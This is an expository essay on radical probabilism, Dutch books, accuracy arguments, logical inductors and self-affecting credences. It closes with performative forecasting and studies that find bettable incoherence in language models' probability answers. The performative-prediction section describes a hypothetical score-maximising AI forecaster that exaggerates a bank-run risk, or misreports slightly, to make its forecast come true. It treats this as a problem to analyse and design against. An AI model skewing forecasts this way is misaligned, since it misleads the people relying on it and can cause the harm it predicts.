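The order of two shifts can matter. Demski's example has a credence of 0.3 that A and B are both true, 0.3 that neither is, 0.2 that only A is, and 0.2 that only B is. If one experience moves B to 0.6 and another then moves A to 0.6, B ends up at about 0.615. In the opposite order, A ends up at about 0.615 and B at 0.6. Jeffrey's remedy was to describe an experience by how strongly it favours a claim instead of by the credence that results. If each experience here favours its claim by 3 to 2, the person multiplies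 the odds of that claim by 3/2, and A and B both end up at about 0.619 in either order.

This method, known as virtual evidence, also lets a person use expert advice without knowing what the experts saw. Suppose someone gives odds of 3 to 1 that an artefact was made on Earth and not by aliens. A metallurgist's tests favour Earth by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's judgement of the style favours aliens by 2 to 1. If the two opinions are independent, the new odds are 3 × 4 ÷ 2 to 1, or 6 to 1, for Earth.

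### What a person may expect of their later credences

The mathematician has no plan for a bookie to exploit, but they may still have expectations about how their credence will change. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a claim today and is certain that their credence will be 0.6 tomorrow. A bookie can buy a ticket on the claim from them today for 0.50 and sell it back tomorrow for 0.60. The person loses 0.10 whether or not the claim is true.

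The problem remains if they are unsure what they will think. Suppose they consider it equally likely that their credence tomorrow will be 0.8 or 0.4, which average 0.6. The bookie again buys the ticket from them for 0.50, and also charges them 0.60 for a certificate that pays whatever their credence turns out to be. Tomorrow, the certificate's payment covers the cost of buying back the ticket, so they lose 0.10 either way. The bookie doesn't have to know how their credence will change.

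To avoid such losses, a person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Conditionalization guarantees this, but the condition also makes sense for people who learn nothing with certainty. Brian Skyrms based radical probabilism on coherence over time, from which he derived coherence at a single time.

Skyrms and Sandy Zabell also argued that such a person's credences must eventually settle down. The reason involves the trader described earlier, who keeps a logical inductor's prices from swinging forever by buying below 0.4 and selling above 0.6. This trader gains at least 0.20 per cycle and never risks more than 0.40. By the averaging condition, the person expects this trading to break even, so the expected number of completed cycles is at most two. The person must therefore be certain that their credence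 won't swing between 0.4 and 0.6 forever.

That certainty can be mistaken. Suppose someone thinks that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, starts with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, and conditionalizes on every toss. If the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time, the credences return to 0.5, and the next toss moves them to 1/3 and 2/3, so they never settle, although the person obeys the averaging condition throughout.

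When there are several claims, we have to check the credences together. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that Ann will come to a party and 0.6 that Bob will, and is certain of learning by tomorrow either that both are coming or that neither is. No single weighting of those two outcomes gives both 0.3 and 0.6. A bookie can buy a ticket on Ann from this person for 0.30 and sell them one on Bob for 0.60. Tomorrow the two tickets will have the same price, so the bookie can reverse both trades and keep 0.30.

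Pettigrew's *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2020) proves in general that a person is open to a sure loss of this kind exactly when their present set of credences is not a weighted average of the sets they might have later. Conditionalization follows as a special case. If daylight will make the person certain of either green or blue, the weights must be their present credences in green and blue, 0.5 each. Only the green case contributes to their credence of 0.4 in "green and wool", so if they become certain of green, their credence in wool must become 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The proof doesn't assume that whatever a person becomes certain of is true, an assumption that Michael Rescorla had found in the earlier arguments.

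A rule that constrains only the average of a person's future credences still allows some silly changes. Suppose a person with a credence of 0.5 in the mathematician's conjecture plans to toss a coin tonight and raise their credence to 0.6 if it lands heads or lower it to 0.4 if it lands tails. The average is still 0.5, so the rule allows this plan. But the bookie can offer bets today that depend on the toss. If the coin lands heads, the bookie buys a ticket from the person at today's price of 0.50 and later sells it back for 0.60. If it lands tails, the bookie sells the person a ticket for 0.50 and later buys it back for 0.40. The person loses 0.10 either way.

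They could avoid this loss only if their credence in the conjecture today, given that their credence tomorrow will be 0.6, were already 0.6. Demski calls this condition strong self-trust. The mathematician can satisfy it by regarding an hour's thought as a guide to the truth, but the coin-tosser fails it because the toss has no bearing on the conjecture.

### Must a person agree with their later self?

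David Christensen thinks that arguments from bets spread over time prove too much. In an example of his that Easwaran and Stern discuss in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, he has a credence of 0.25 in rain and his wife has a credence of 0.5. A bookie bets him $1 against his $3 that it will rain, and bets her $2 against her $2 that it will not. Each finds the bet fair, but the bookie makes $1 from the couple whether or not it rains. Nobody would conclude that married people must agree about rain, so it is unclear why a person today must agree with the same person tomorrow.

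Easwaran and Stern reply that the arguments apply to any group of people, or of one person's selves at different times, that shares a goal and can coordinate its choices. One person's earlier and later selves usually meet these conditions better than two people do, but not always. So there is sometimes rational pressure on a person to be coherent over time, and sometimes similar pressure on a group.

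Demski's example of a psychedelic pill shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose someone knows that a pill they are about to take will raise their credence in some wild theory to 0.9. A bookie could use the change to guarantee them a loss, but it would be absurd for the person to adopt a credence of 0.9 now to prevent this. They should keep their current credence and, if they can, avoid bookies after taking the pill. The sure loss shows that their credences before and after the pill conflict, but not which one is wrong. According to Demski, a radical probabilist trusts the results of their own reasoning, not whatever they happen to believe next.

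### Why a bounded reasoner needs this freedom

Demski argues that limited computation gives the best reason to accept Jeffrey's view, though Jeffrey himself was not especially concerned with it. The betting argument for conditionalization works only against people who know how they will update, and bounded reasoners often can't know this, because they cannot predict the result of a computation before running it. They also have good reason to change their credences when a computation finishes, even if they have observed nothing.

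To conditionalize on the result of their own thinking, the mathematician would need credences, before they started, about everything they might think of and what each idea would show. Working those out could take longer than the hour. On Pettigrew's account of logical learning, thinking rules out worlds as observation does. That fits a completed proof, but it fits this hour less well because the mathematician has neither proved nor refuted anything.

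Demski argues that a reasoner can follow a formula without being able to predict what it will produce. This responds to the worry that a computer, because it updates by a formula, will depart from conditionalization in predictable ways that a bookie can exploit. A bookie with a much faster computer could predict the formula's output, but losing to that bookie doesn't show irrationality, because the bookie is like one who has already computed a remote digit of pi.

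Logical inductors, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit without limit, are an example. An inductor runs a fixed program but does not conditionalize on a list of evidence. Its future prices are the results of a computation, so its market includes sentences about them. Suppose that the price of some sentence is repeatedly 0.50 when the market's expected value for its later price is 0.60. A trader can buy the sentence for 0.50 and sell, for 0.60, a combination of shares that will be worth the sentence's later price. Selling the sentence at that later price covers what the trader owes on the combination, leaving a profit of 0.10 each time. Since no efficient trader can do this forever, the gap between the current price and the expected later price must shrink towards zero.

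Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a form of self-trust. Roughly, in the long run, an inductor's price for a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 0.8, is at least about 0.8. They did not require exact agreement with the later price, because that requirement fails for some sentences about the inductor's own prices.

An inductor's prices must converge, so it also cannot swing endlessly like the person with the coin, even if it assigned probability 1 to the swings stopping.

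### Accuracy across time

Greaves and Wallace use a person's present credences to judge their plans. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, doubt that plans should be judged this way, since the evidence may support those credences poorly. Greaves and Wallace also assume that people should minimise expected inaccuracy, but theorists who allow risk aversion reject this. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore add the inaccuracy of the present credences to the inaccuracy of the credences the person will have under their plan. They argue that if the plan departs from conditionalization, some other combination of credences and plan has a lower total inaccuracy in every possible case.

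Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a counterexample to one claim in their theorem. The counterexample makes their argument unsound as stated, and Nielsen looked for a repair. De Bona and Staffel, who rely on the improved version, report that the central result holds: for every non-conditionalizing combination, some conditionalizing one beats it in all cases.

That argument still assumes a fixed list of evidence. Pettigrew's later paper drops this assumption by applying the same method directly to present credences and possible later ones. For the person with a credence of 0.5 today and 0.6 tomorrow, the two Brier penalties add up to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 if the claim is true and 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 if it is false. A credence of 0.55 on both days would give totals of 0.405 and 0.605, which are lower by 0.005 in each case.

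Pettigrew proves that some alternative does better in every case exactly when the present credences are not a weighted average of the possible later ones. The accuracy and betting arguments therefore support the same basic norm, and both apply to the mathematician as well as the person in daylight. Neither argument determines whether to change the earlier credence or the later one. In this example the alternative lowers tomorrow's credence, which would be strange advice if tomorrow's credence came from better thinking.

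The betting and accuracy arguments give different results in a borderline case. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 today and might have either 0.5 or 0.6 tomorrow. A bookie who buys a ticket today and sells it back at tomorrow's price might gain 0.10 and cannot lose. But no alternative is more accurate in every case, because if the credence stays at 0.5, any other pair of credences is less accurate either when the claim is true or when it is false. Pettigrew therefore finds a betting argument, but no accuracy-dominance argument, for a stricter norm that requires every possible later credence to have positive weight in the average.

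### A rival to Jeffrey's rule

Accuracy arguments give a surprising answer about the candlelit cloth. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proposed that when experience fixes a new credence in green, the person should choose the remaining credences so as to minimise expected inaccuracy, judged by their old credences. With the Brier score, this means choosing the permitted credences closest to the old ones in ordinary straight-line distance. Instead of multiplying the credences in each row by the same number, the person adds the same amount to each:

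| | Old credence | Jeffrey's rule | Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green wool | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Green cotton | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Blue wool | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Blue cotton | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.740 |

Their rule scores better on the measure they chose, but it lowers the credence in wool given green from 0.8 to about 0.71, even though the person has seen only a hint of colour.

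*Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating* gives a more alarming example. You are 95% sure that a car behind a door is blue rather than red, and you have a credence of about 0.0005 in ghosts, which you consider unrelated to the colour of cars. The door opens, and in fairly good light you become 99% sure that the car is red. To raise "red" to 0.99, Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule adds about 0.47 to both "red and ghosts" and "red and no ghosts", and it reduces "blue and ghosts" to 0. You are now about 47% sure that there are ghosts. Your credence in ghosts would not change under Jeffrey's rule, or if you became certain that the car was red and conditionalized.

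Levinstein blames the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which here gives a penalty of −ln x for a credence of x in the possibility that turns out to be actual, leads to Jeffrey's rule. In the cloth example, the person has to choose a credence x in green wool, which leaves 0.7 − x for green cotton. The part of the expected penalty that depends on this choice is

−0.4 ln x − 0.1 ln(0.7 − x)

It is lowest when 0.4/x = 0.1/(0.7 − x), which gives x = 0.56 and keeps the two green credences in their old ratio of 4 to 1. Over all four possibilities, the expected logarithmic penalty is about 1.367 for Jeffrey's rule and 1.382 for the rival.

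A defender of the Brier score could add rigidity as a separate requirement, and Jeffrey's rule would follow. Levinstein objects that this is ad hoc, because if accuracy is what matters, a person shouldn't give up expected accuracy to preserve a relationship between old credences.

Another response is that the old credences shouldn't be used to evaluate the new ones. On the old credences, the best credence in green is 0.5, which the experience has already given the person reason to abandon. Levinstein replies that a good policy for responding to evidence should produce credences that are a good basis for ranking other credences by accuracy. Before the glimpse, someone who measures accuracy by the Brier score but updates by Jeffrey's rule will rank the credences of a stranger who follows the rival rule above the ones they would adopt themselves. Levinstein finds this odd, though he admits that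 the argument is rough.

The response seems stronger than Levinstein allows. If the candle reveals only colour, the person can assess expected accuracy using credences that give green a total weight of 0.7 and keep the old proportions within each colour. Under every strictly proper rule, including Brier's, the credences with the best expected accuracy are then exactly those, which are Jeffrey's. Rigidity in this case describes what the candle can show, so it isn't an arbitrary extra. Levinstein's proposal also fits awkwardly with his own view that accuracy gets its value from practical success. If the decisions a person expects to face determine their scoring rule, those decisions would also determine how a glimpse of cloth should change their beliefs about wool. Conditionalization on a certain fact avoids this problem because all strictly proper rules agree on it.

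### Learning from an incoherent starting point

So far everyone has been coherent at each moment, but bounded reasoners often are not. Suppose Jane and Clara both have a credence of 0.4 that a piece of cloth is green wool, 0.4 that it is green cotton, 0.9 that it is green and 0.1 that it is blue. Their credences in the two kinds of green cloth add up to 0.8 instead of 0.9, so a bookie can be sure of winning 0.10 from either of them with stakes of at most 1 per bet. If they learn that the cloth is green, Jane plans to have credences of 0.5 in wool and 0.5 in cotton, while Clara plans to have 0.3 and 0.7.

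Both plans lead to coherent credences, and the usual Dutch strategy argument gives no reason to prefer either, since both women already face a sure loss. De Bona and Staffel compare the size of the loss before and after including the plan. Jane's plan leaves it at 0.10, and Clara's raises it to 0.23. Any planned credence in wool from 4/9 to 5/9 adds nothing to the loss. De Bona and Staffel call this property *tolerant conditionalization*. For a coherent person it is the same as conditionalization, and for anyone else it amounts to conditionalizing one of the coherent sets of credences closest to their own, measured by the total change.

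Accuracy also gives some support to Jane's plan. For the three exclusive possibilities (green wool, green cotton and blue), the coherent credences nearest to hers by the Brier score are about 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133. These are more accurate than hers in every case, and conditionalizing them on green also gives 0.5 for wool, so Jane can make her present credences coherent without changing her plan.

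Tolerant conditionalization even covers someone who learns nothing. If Jane "learns" a trivial truth, such as that the cloth is either green or not, she should move to a nearest coherent set of credences. She then changes her mind without new evidence, as radical probabilism was meant to allow. De Bona and Staffel do not make this a strict requirement. If Jane realises that her 0.4 for green cotton was a slip, she should correct it, even if another repair would be smaller. Their method still assumes a fixed list of possible evidence, so it doesn't cover what Jane should do when she sees the cloth by candlelight.

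### Does anything go?

Radical probabilism can seem to leave too few constraints. Almost any change in belief could be rational for someone, as long as it doesn't raise a credence from 0, and any such change counts as Bayesian with a suitable choice of virtual evidence. Demski says that no single update can be condemned as irrational.

The averaging condition does not decide between the two rules for the cloth. Suppose the person thinks that the candlelight is equally likely to move their credence in green to 0.7 or to 0.3. If it moves to 0.3, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.24, 0.06, 0.42 and 0.28 for the four kinds of cloth in the order of the table, and Leitgeb and Pettigrew's gives 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.3. Under each rule, the two possible results average to the old credences. No set of bets guarantees a loss to someone who plans to follow Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule here and trusts the results,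 although Demski says that people who know how they will update must do so rigidly or face a sure loss. To fault this plan, we have to add the assumption that the glimpse gives no information about wool except through the colour.

Requiring self-trust rules out more, including the coin-tosser, but the requirement depends on which processes a person regards as reasoning. Someone who trusts their dreams could meet it by updating on them every morning. Demski acknowledges that we have no clear specification of our own thinking, so we can't always tell whether something continues it or disrupts it.

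Demski adds that credences should converge and be calibrated. If the claims a person gives a credence of 0.8 come true 90% of the time, they should notice this and raise their credences in similar claims, even without new evidence about any one of them. A bookie who bets against poor calibration risks losing money before making a profit. Poor calibration is therefore a fault by the standard of logical induction, but it does not expose the reasoner to a sure loss of the traditional kind.

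These further norms come from a choice about which bookies a reasoner must be able to withstand, not from giving up conditionalization. A person who conditionalizes could be held to the same standard. The norms do not settle whether the mathematician should have moved to 0.6 this evening, because an inductor may change its prices in any way on any finite number of days. If the mathematician has kept a record, their best evidence on that question is how often conjectures that looked this promising after an hour turned out to be true.

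## A sentence whose truth depends on the credence given to it

The arguments about accuracy and betting have so far relied on a sentence's truth being independent of the credence given to it. The mathematician's credence doesn't affect whether the conjecture is true, and expecting rain doesn't make it rain. Now suppose that a machine will read Nora's credences at noon and switch on a lamp if and only if her credence that the lamp will come on is below 0.5. Let S be the sentence "the lamp will come on". Nora knows how the machine works, and she knows her own credences.

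If her credence in S is 0.3, the lamp will come on, so 0.3 is too low. If her credence is 0.9 or exactly 0.5, the lamp will stay off, so it is too high. In 2013 Michael Caie used a case of this kind to argue that rational credences can be incoherent.

### The most accurate credences

The table gives Nora's Brier score for several pairs of credences.

| Credence in S | Credence in not-S | Lamp | Brier score |
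|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | on | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | on | 1.125 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | on | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | off | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | off | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | off | 2 |

No pair has a lower penalty than 0.5 in S and 1 in not-S, which is incoherent because the credences add up to 1.5. The best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has twice the penalty. The extra penalty comes from the credence in not-S, which has no effect on the lamp. Once Nora has settled on 0.5 in S, she can work out that the lamp will stay off and become certain of not-S.

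The same reasoning works for any scoring rule that adds the penalties for the two credences. Whatever Nora's credence in S is, the most accurate credence in not-S is 0 if the lamp will come on and 1 if it won't, and in neither case do the two credences sum to 1. So if she chooses her credences by how accurate they will be once she has them, she will always be incoherent.

This is consistent with the accuracy-dominance theorem, which compares pairs of credences with the lamp held fixed. The coherent pair (0.25, 0.75) scores 0.125 better than (0.5, 1) whether the lamp is on or off. But Nora can't hold the lamp fixed. If she moved to the coherent pair, the lamp would come on and her score would worsen from 0.25 to 1.125. Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* describes a practical version of the mistake of holding the outcome fixed. Tonight someone will either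 eat heartily or go hungry. Leaving the oven off saves the cost of the gas in both cases, so it looks like the better option, but it also causes them to go hungry.

### Every price loses

A bookie who sees Nora's credence in S can always win money from her. If her credence is below 0.5, the bookie buys a ticket on S from her, and the ticket pays 1. If it is 0.5 or more, the bookie sells her the ticket, which pays nothing. She loses at least 0.50 either way.

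The bookie uses only Nora's credence and the machine's rule, and she knows both. She therefore can't blame her loss on ignorance, as could someone who loses a bet on a remote digit of pi to a bookie who has already computed it. With a credence of 0.5, she can work out that S is false, so she would be foolish to pay 0.50 for a ticket on it. The bet reveals a conflict between her credence and what she knows, but she can't remove the conflict by changing her credence, because the lamp would change too.

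Her credence in not-S does affect how much she loses. If her credences in S and not-S are both 0.5, the bookie gains 0.50 by selling her a ticket on S and another 0.50 by buying one on not-S from her. If her credence in not-S is 1 instead, the bookie gains only the 0.50 from the ticket on S. So Nora does best against this bookie with the same incoherent pair that is best for accuracy.

A traditional Dutch book gives the opposite ranking, because it must make the bookie a profit whether the lamp is on or off. No such book exists against (0.5, 0.5). Against (0.5, 1), the bookie sells Nora both tickets for 1.50 and pays out 1. The rankings differ only because they count different cases as possible. If we count only cases in which Nora has her actual credences, each pair of credences leaves one possible case, and she loses in it. But the coherent pairs avoid a sure loss if we count both states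 of the lamp for every pair. Mahtani's complaint that the arguments depend on an unexplained choice of worlds is hard to answer here.

### How a logical inductor prices such sentences

Such sentences also occur in arithmetic, where Gödel's methods produce sentences that refer to the price a program will give them. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem about the case where the program is a logical inductor, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit without limit.

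Take a computable logical inductor over consistent axioms that can represent every computable function. Let p be a rational number strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose that an efficient program writes out sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on such that, for every n, the axioms prove

Sₙ ↔ (the price of Sₙ on day n is less than p)

Then the price of Sₙ on day n tends to p as n grows.

To see why, let p be 0.5. If the price on day n were repeatedly 0.45, the sentences for those days would be true. A trader could buy a share at 0.45, wait for the proof, collect 1 and repeat this forever. If the price were repeatedly 0.55, the sentences would be false, and a trader could make unlimited gains by selling.

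At a price of exactly 0.5, Nora's bookie would still profit by selling. But a logical inductor only has to withstand traders who respond continuously to prices. Such a trader might buy 100 × (0.5 − q) shares at a price of q. At 0.499 it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 0.05, and at 0.5 it does nothing. A trader with a steeper response can profit from a smaller gap, so the prices have to keep getting closer to 0.5.

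The prices end up so close to the threshold p that no efficient trader can predict which side a price will fall on. If p is 0.8, the proportion of true sentences in the list keeps returning to values arbitrarily close to 0.8. The theorem covers only the price of each sentence on its own day. Afterwards, anyone with enough computing power can calculate that day's price and find out whether the sentence was true, and the sentence's price then moves to 0 or 1.

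The price of not-Sₙ tends to 1 − p, because the inductor learns that exactly one of the two sentences is true. When p is 0.5, the two prices therefore approach (0.5, 0.5) rather than the more accurate (0.5, 1). If they stayed at (0.5, 1), a trader could sell one share of each every day for 1.50 and pay out only 1. A reasoner who always chose the credences that would turn out most accurate would therefore not be a logical inductor.

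The continuity condition excludes Nora's bookie, who needs hardly any computing power. One defence of the condition is that real instruments are never perfectly precise. Suppose the machine sometimes misreads Nora slightly, so that the chance of the lamp coming on falls steadily from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at a credence of 0.51. A credence of 0.5 then matches the chance, and a bookie who sees Nora's credence has no advantage. But coherence still isn't the most accurate choice. A credence of 0.51 that the lamp will come on and 1 that it won't are certain to give an inaccuracy score of about 0.26, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 still score 0.5.

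### Giving up one truth to gain ten

Hilary Greaves published several related cases in 2013, which Konek and Levinstein discuss in detail. In one, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she trusts what she sees and sets x to 1, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best option is then to give each a credence of 0.5, for a total Brier score of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can lower x to 0, all ten will certainly come out. She can be certain of that too, so her only error is about the first child, and her score is 1.

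With these credences, Emily's score depends on x as follows:

expected score = (1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2) × (1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

This is lowest when x is 0. With only four children in the summerhouse, the expected score would be 1 for every value of x, and with five or more, taking the bribe improves her expected accuracy. On some other accuracy measures, taking the bribe would not improve it with ten children, but Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure one can construct a case in which it does.

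Emily's credences are coherent whether or not she takes the bribe, so her case raises a different worry from Nora's. The worry in Emily's case is that pursuing accuracy can lead someone to deny what they can plainly see.

In two of Greaves's other cases, the chance that a single claim is true depends on a person's credence in it. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Any credence he has will match the chance, but only 0 and 1 guarantee perfect accuracy. Alice's boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces.

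### Should beliefs be judged by their effects?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce and Pettigrew apply the dominance argument only where credences don't influence the truth, so they accept limits on when rationality requires coherence. The encyclopedia's example is a mind-reader who controls the truth of X. If someone has credences of exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, the mind-reader makes X true, and their Brier score is 0.05. If they have any other credences, the mind-reader makes X false when their credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise, so they score at least 0.25. Joyce and Pettigrew agree that the incoherent pair (0.8, 0.1) is the only one that isn't irrational here.

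In such cases, Joyce uses causal decision theory, which judges options by what they would bring about. He also requires an option to be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best to someone who supposes that they have finally chosen it. Nora's pair (0.5, 1) passes, because any other pair would receive a higher penalty once the machine had responded.

Pettigrew omits this condition, and the omission could make a difference. Suppose the machine set the lamp yesterday, after perfectly predicting Nora's credence at noon. Her credence is now evidence about the lamp but no longer affects it. If she settles on a credence below 0.5, she can infer that the lamp is on, and certainty of S looks better. If she settles on 0.5 or above, certainty of not-S looks better. Every pair therefore fails Joyce's condition. Without the condition, she can compare the pairs using the credence about the lamp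 she had before deciding, and a strictly proper rule then favours a coherent pair.

Konek and Levinstein reject the assumption that we should judge credences by what they bring about. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Konek and Levinstein say that beliefs, like the record, are good to the extent that they fit the world, while actions are good to the extent that they change it in desirable ways. The *act* of adopting a credence can therefore be a good way to produce accuracy even when the resulting *state* of belief is bad.

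On this view, if Emily cares only about accuracy, her best action is to take the bribe. But once she has taken it, she can see that certainty about all eleven children would be more accurate than her own credences. Konek and Levinstein conclude that she would be irrational to have those credences, because epistemic rationality concerns states of belief. They admit that she cannot both take the bribe and avoid having those credences.

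The argument needs an extra principle. Emily's credences after the bribe are coherent, so if she uses them to calculate expected penalties under a strictly proper rule, they will have the lowest expected penalty. Konek and Levinstein therefore say that her estimates of accuracy should follow the chances she knows about, even where her credences don't. They grant that this principle isn't fully general, because an agent might gain accuracy by forming false opinions about the chances themselves. It is also unclear in what sense Emily still knows that the child is there when she has credence 0 that it is.

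Konek and Levinstein say their treatment extends to Caie's cases. It removes Nora's reason to be incoherent but gives her no credences she can be satisfied with. While the lamp is going to stay off, she prefers credences of 0 in S and 1 in not-S, but if she adopted them, the lamp would come on. She would then prefer the reverse, and adopting that would turn the lamp off. Alice has a similar problem at any credence except 0.5. If her credence is 0.8, her chance is 0.2, so she prefers a credence of 0.2, but if she adopted it, her chance would be 0.8.

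Kurt Sylvan's view leads to a similar reply, because he holds that we should respect the value of accuracy rather than promote it. Caie and Selim Berker instead take these cases as a reason to give up the accuracy argument for coherence. The argument can still apply to claims whose truth doesn't depend on a person's credences, such as most claims about digits of pi and tomorrow's weather. But the cases undermine the idea that coherence is always the best means to accurate beliefs.

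### Forecasts that influence what they predict

Public forecasts can also affect what happens. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, most work on scoring rules assumes that they don't, and McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) showed that when forecasts can affect outcomes, strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome of a yes-or-no question. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem within a particular model.

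Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the problem more generally, motivated by proposals for "oracle" AI systems, which would make predictions but not pursue goals of their own. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it matches what the expert believes will happen once the forecast is public. If the chance of an outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one fixed point exists. Nora has no fixed point when the machine reads her perfectly, because the chance jumps from 1 to 0.

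In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is x, the chance of a run is

x − 1.5 × (x − 0.1) × (x − 0.6) × (x − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table gives the expected squared penalty at each, and for a forecast that a run is certain.

| Forecast | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected penalty |
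|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A forecast of 1 has the lowest expected penalty. An expert who cares only about the score will therefore announce that a run is certain, which exaggerates the danger and helps cause the run, even though an honest forecast of 0.1 was available.

Smaller distortions are hard to avoid. Let f(x) be the chance of the outcome after a forecast of x, and f′(x) the rate at which it changes with the forecast. At a fixed point, the expected squared penalty changes at the rate

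(1 − 2x) × f′(x)

Unless x is 0.5 or f′(x) is 0, the expert can gain by moving slightly away from the honest forecast, because a slight misreport barely reduces accuracy and can make the outcome more predictable. For example, if the chance is 0.64 + 0.2x, the honest forecast is 0.8, but the expert's best forecast is 0.9, which makes the chance only 0.82. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any smooth, strictly proper rule, under fairly mild conditions on how the influence varies, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the best forecast under the Brier score and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

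A better scoring rule can solve this only partly. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some strictly proper rules bring the best forecast as close to honesty as desired, but they penalize some errors far more than others. Suppose that a change in the forecast can shift the chance by at most the same amount, and the client wants an error of at most 0.01. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, a small misreport near 2/3 is penalized about 130,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 1/2. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. The expert also still prefers some fixed points to others, and so might choose the honest forecast that leads to a run. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

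Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest changing what the expert optimises. The expert treats the chances as fixed, chooses the best forecast for them, looks at how the chances have changed, and repeats. If the forecasts converge, they converge to a fixed point. Like Konek and Levinstein's way of judging beliefs, this method gives no credit for influencing the world. If each trader in a prediction market is too small to move the price much, the market has a similar effect, and its equilibrium price is close to a fixed point.

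The repeated process doesn't always settle. If Alice used it to forecast her own promotion, starting from 0.8, her forecasts would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. In the bank example it settles, but the result depends on the starting point. Forecasts that start below 0.6 move towards 0.1, in which case the bank will probably survive, while those that start above 0.6 move towards 0.9.

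## Language models tested and trained against arbitrage

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Many people now ask them for probabilities, such as the chance that a share price will fall or that a candidate will win an election. It is disputed whether the answers express beliefs, but people act on them either way. A researcher can therefore treat the answers as credences, look for bets that exploit them, and later check how close the credences were to the truth.

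### Finding the most profitable bets

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about stock returns. Each query gave a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability of one event on the next trading day. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. Combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "a large fall or a large rise". Each query went to a separate session, so the model never saw its other answers.

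To find a Dutch book, a bettor chooses a stake for each of the 14 events, positive to buy and negative to sell, with absolute values that add up to at most 1. The bets have four possible results, one for each range, and the worst of these is the guaranteed profit. Each result is a linear function of the stakes, so linear programming can find the stakes that maximize the guaranteed profit.

In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to a second and 0.8167 to "one or the other". The first two add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges and sell a third of a ticket on the combined event. The payouts always cancel, which leaves a profit of about 0.011.

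GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, allowing an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, allowing 0.199. Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores per question ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings).

Part of this contrast comes from the Brier score, because the improvement that a repair guarantees is a *squared* distance. Small errors of coherence therefore hardly reduce accuracy. When the guaranteed profit is 0.002, moving to the nearest coherent answers guarantees an improvement of at most 0.000004 per question. For Mistral Small 3.2, the guaranteed improvement averages at least 0.0028, a noticeable share of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models.

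Andrews and Sarkar then varied the way they questioned GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant remarks, even a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, made it less coherent, and some increased the profit about tenfold. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one query almost eliminated the incoherence. 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence.

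### Separate chats and single chats

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about politics, business and world events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Across three models and three kinds of check, more than half of the scenarios usually produced a Dutch book. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

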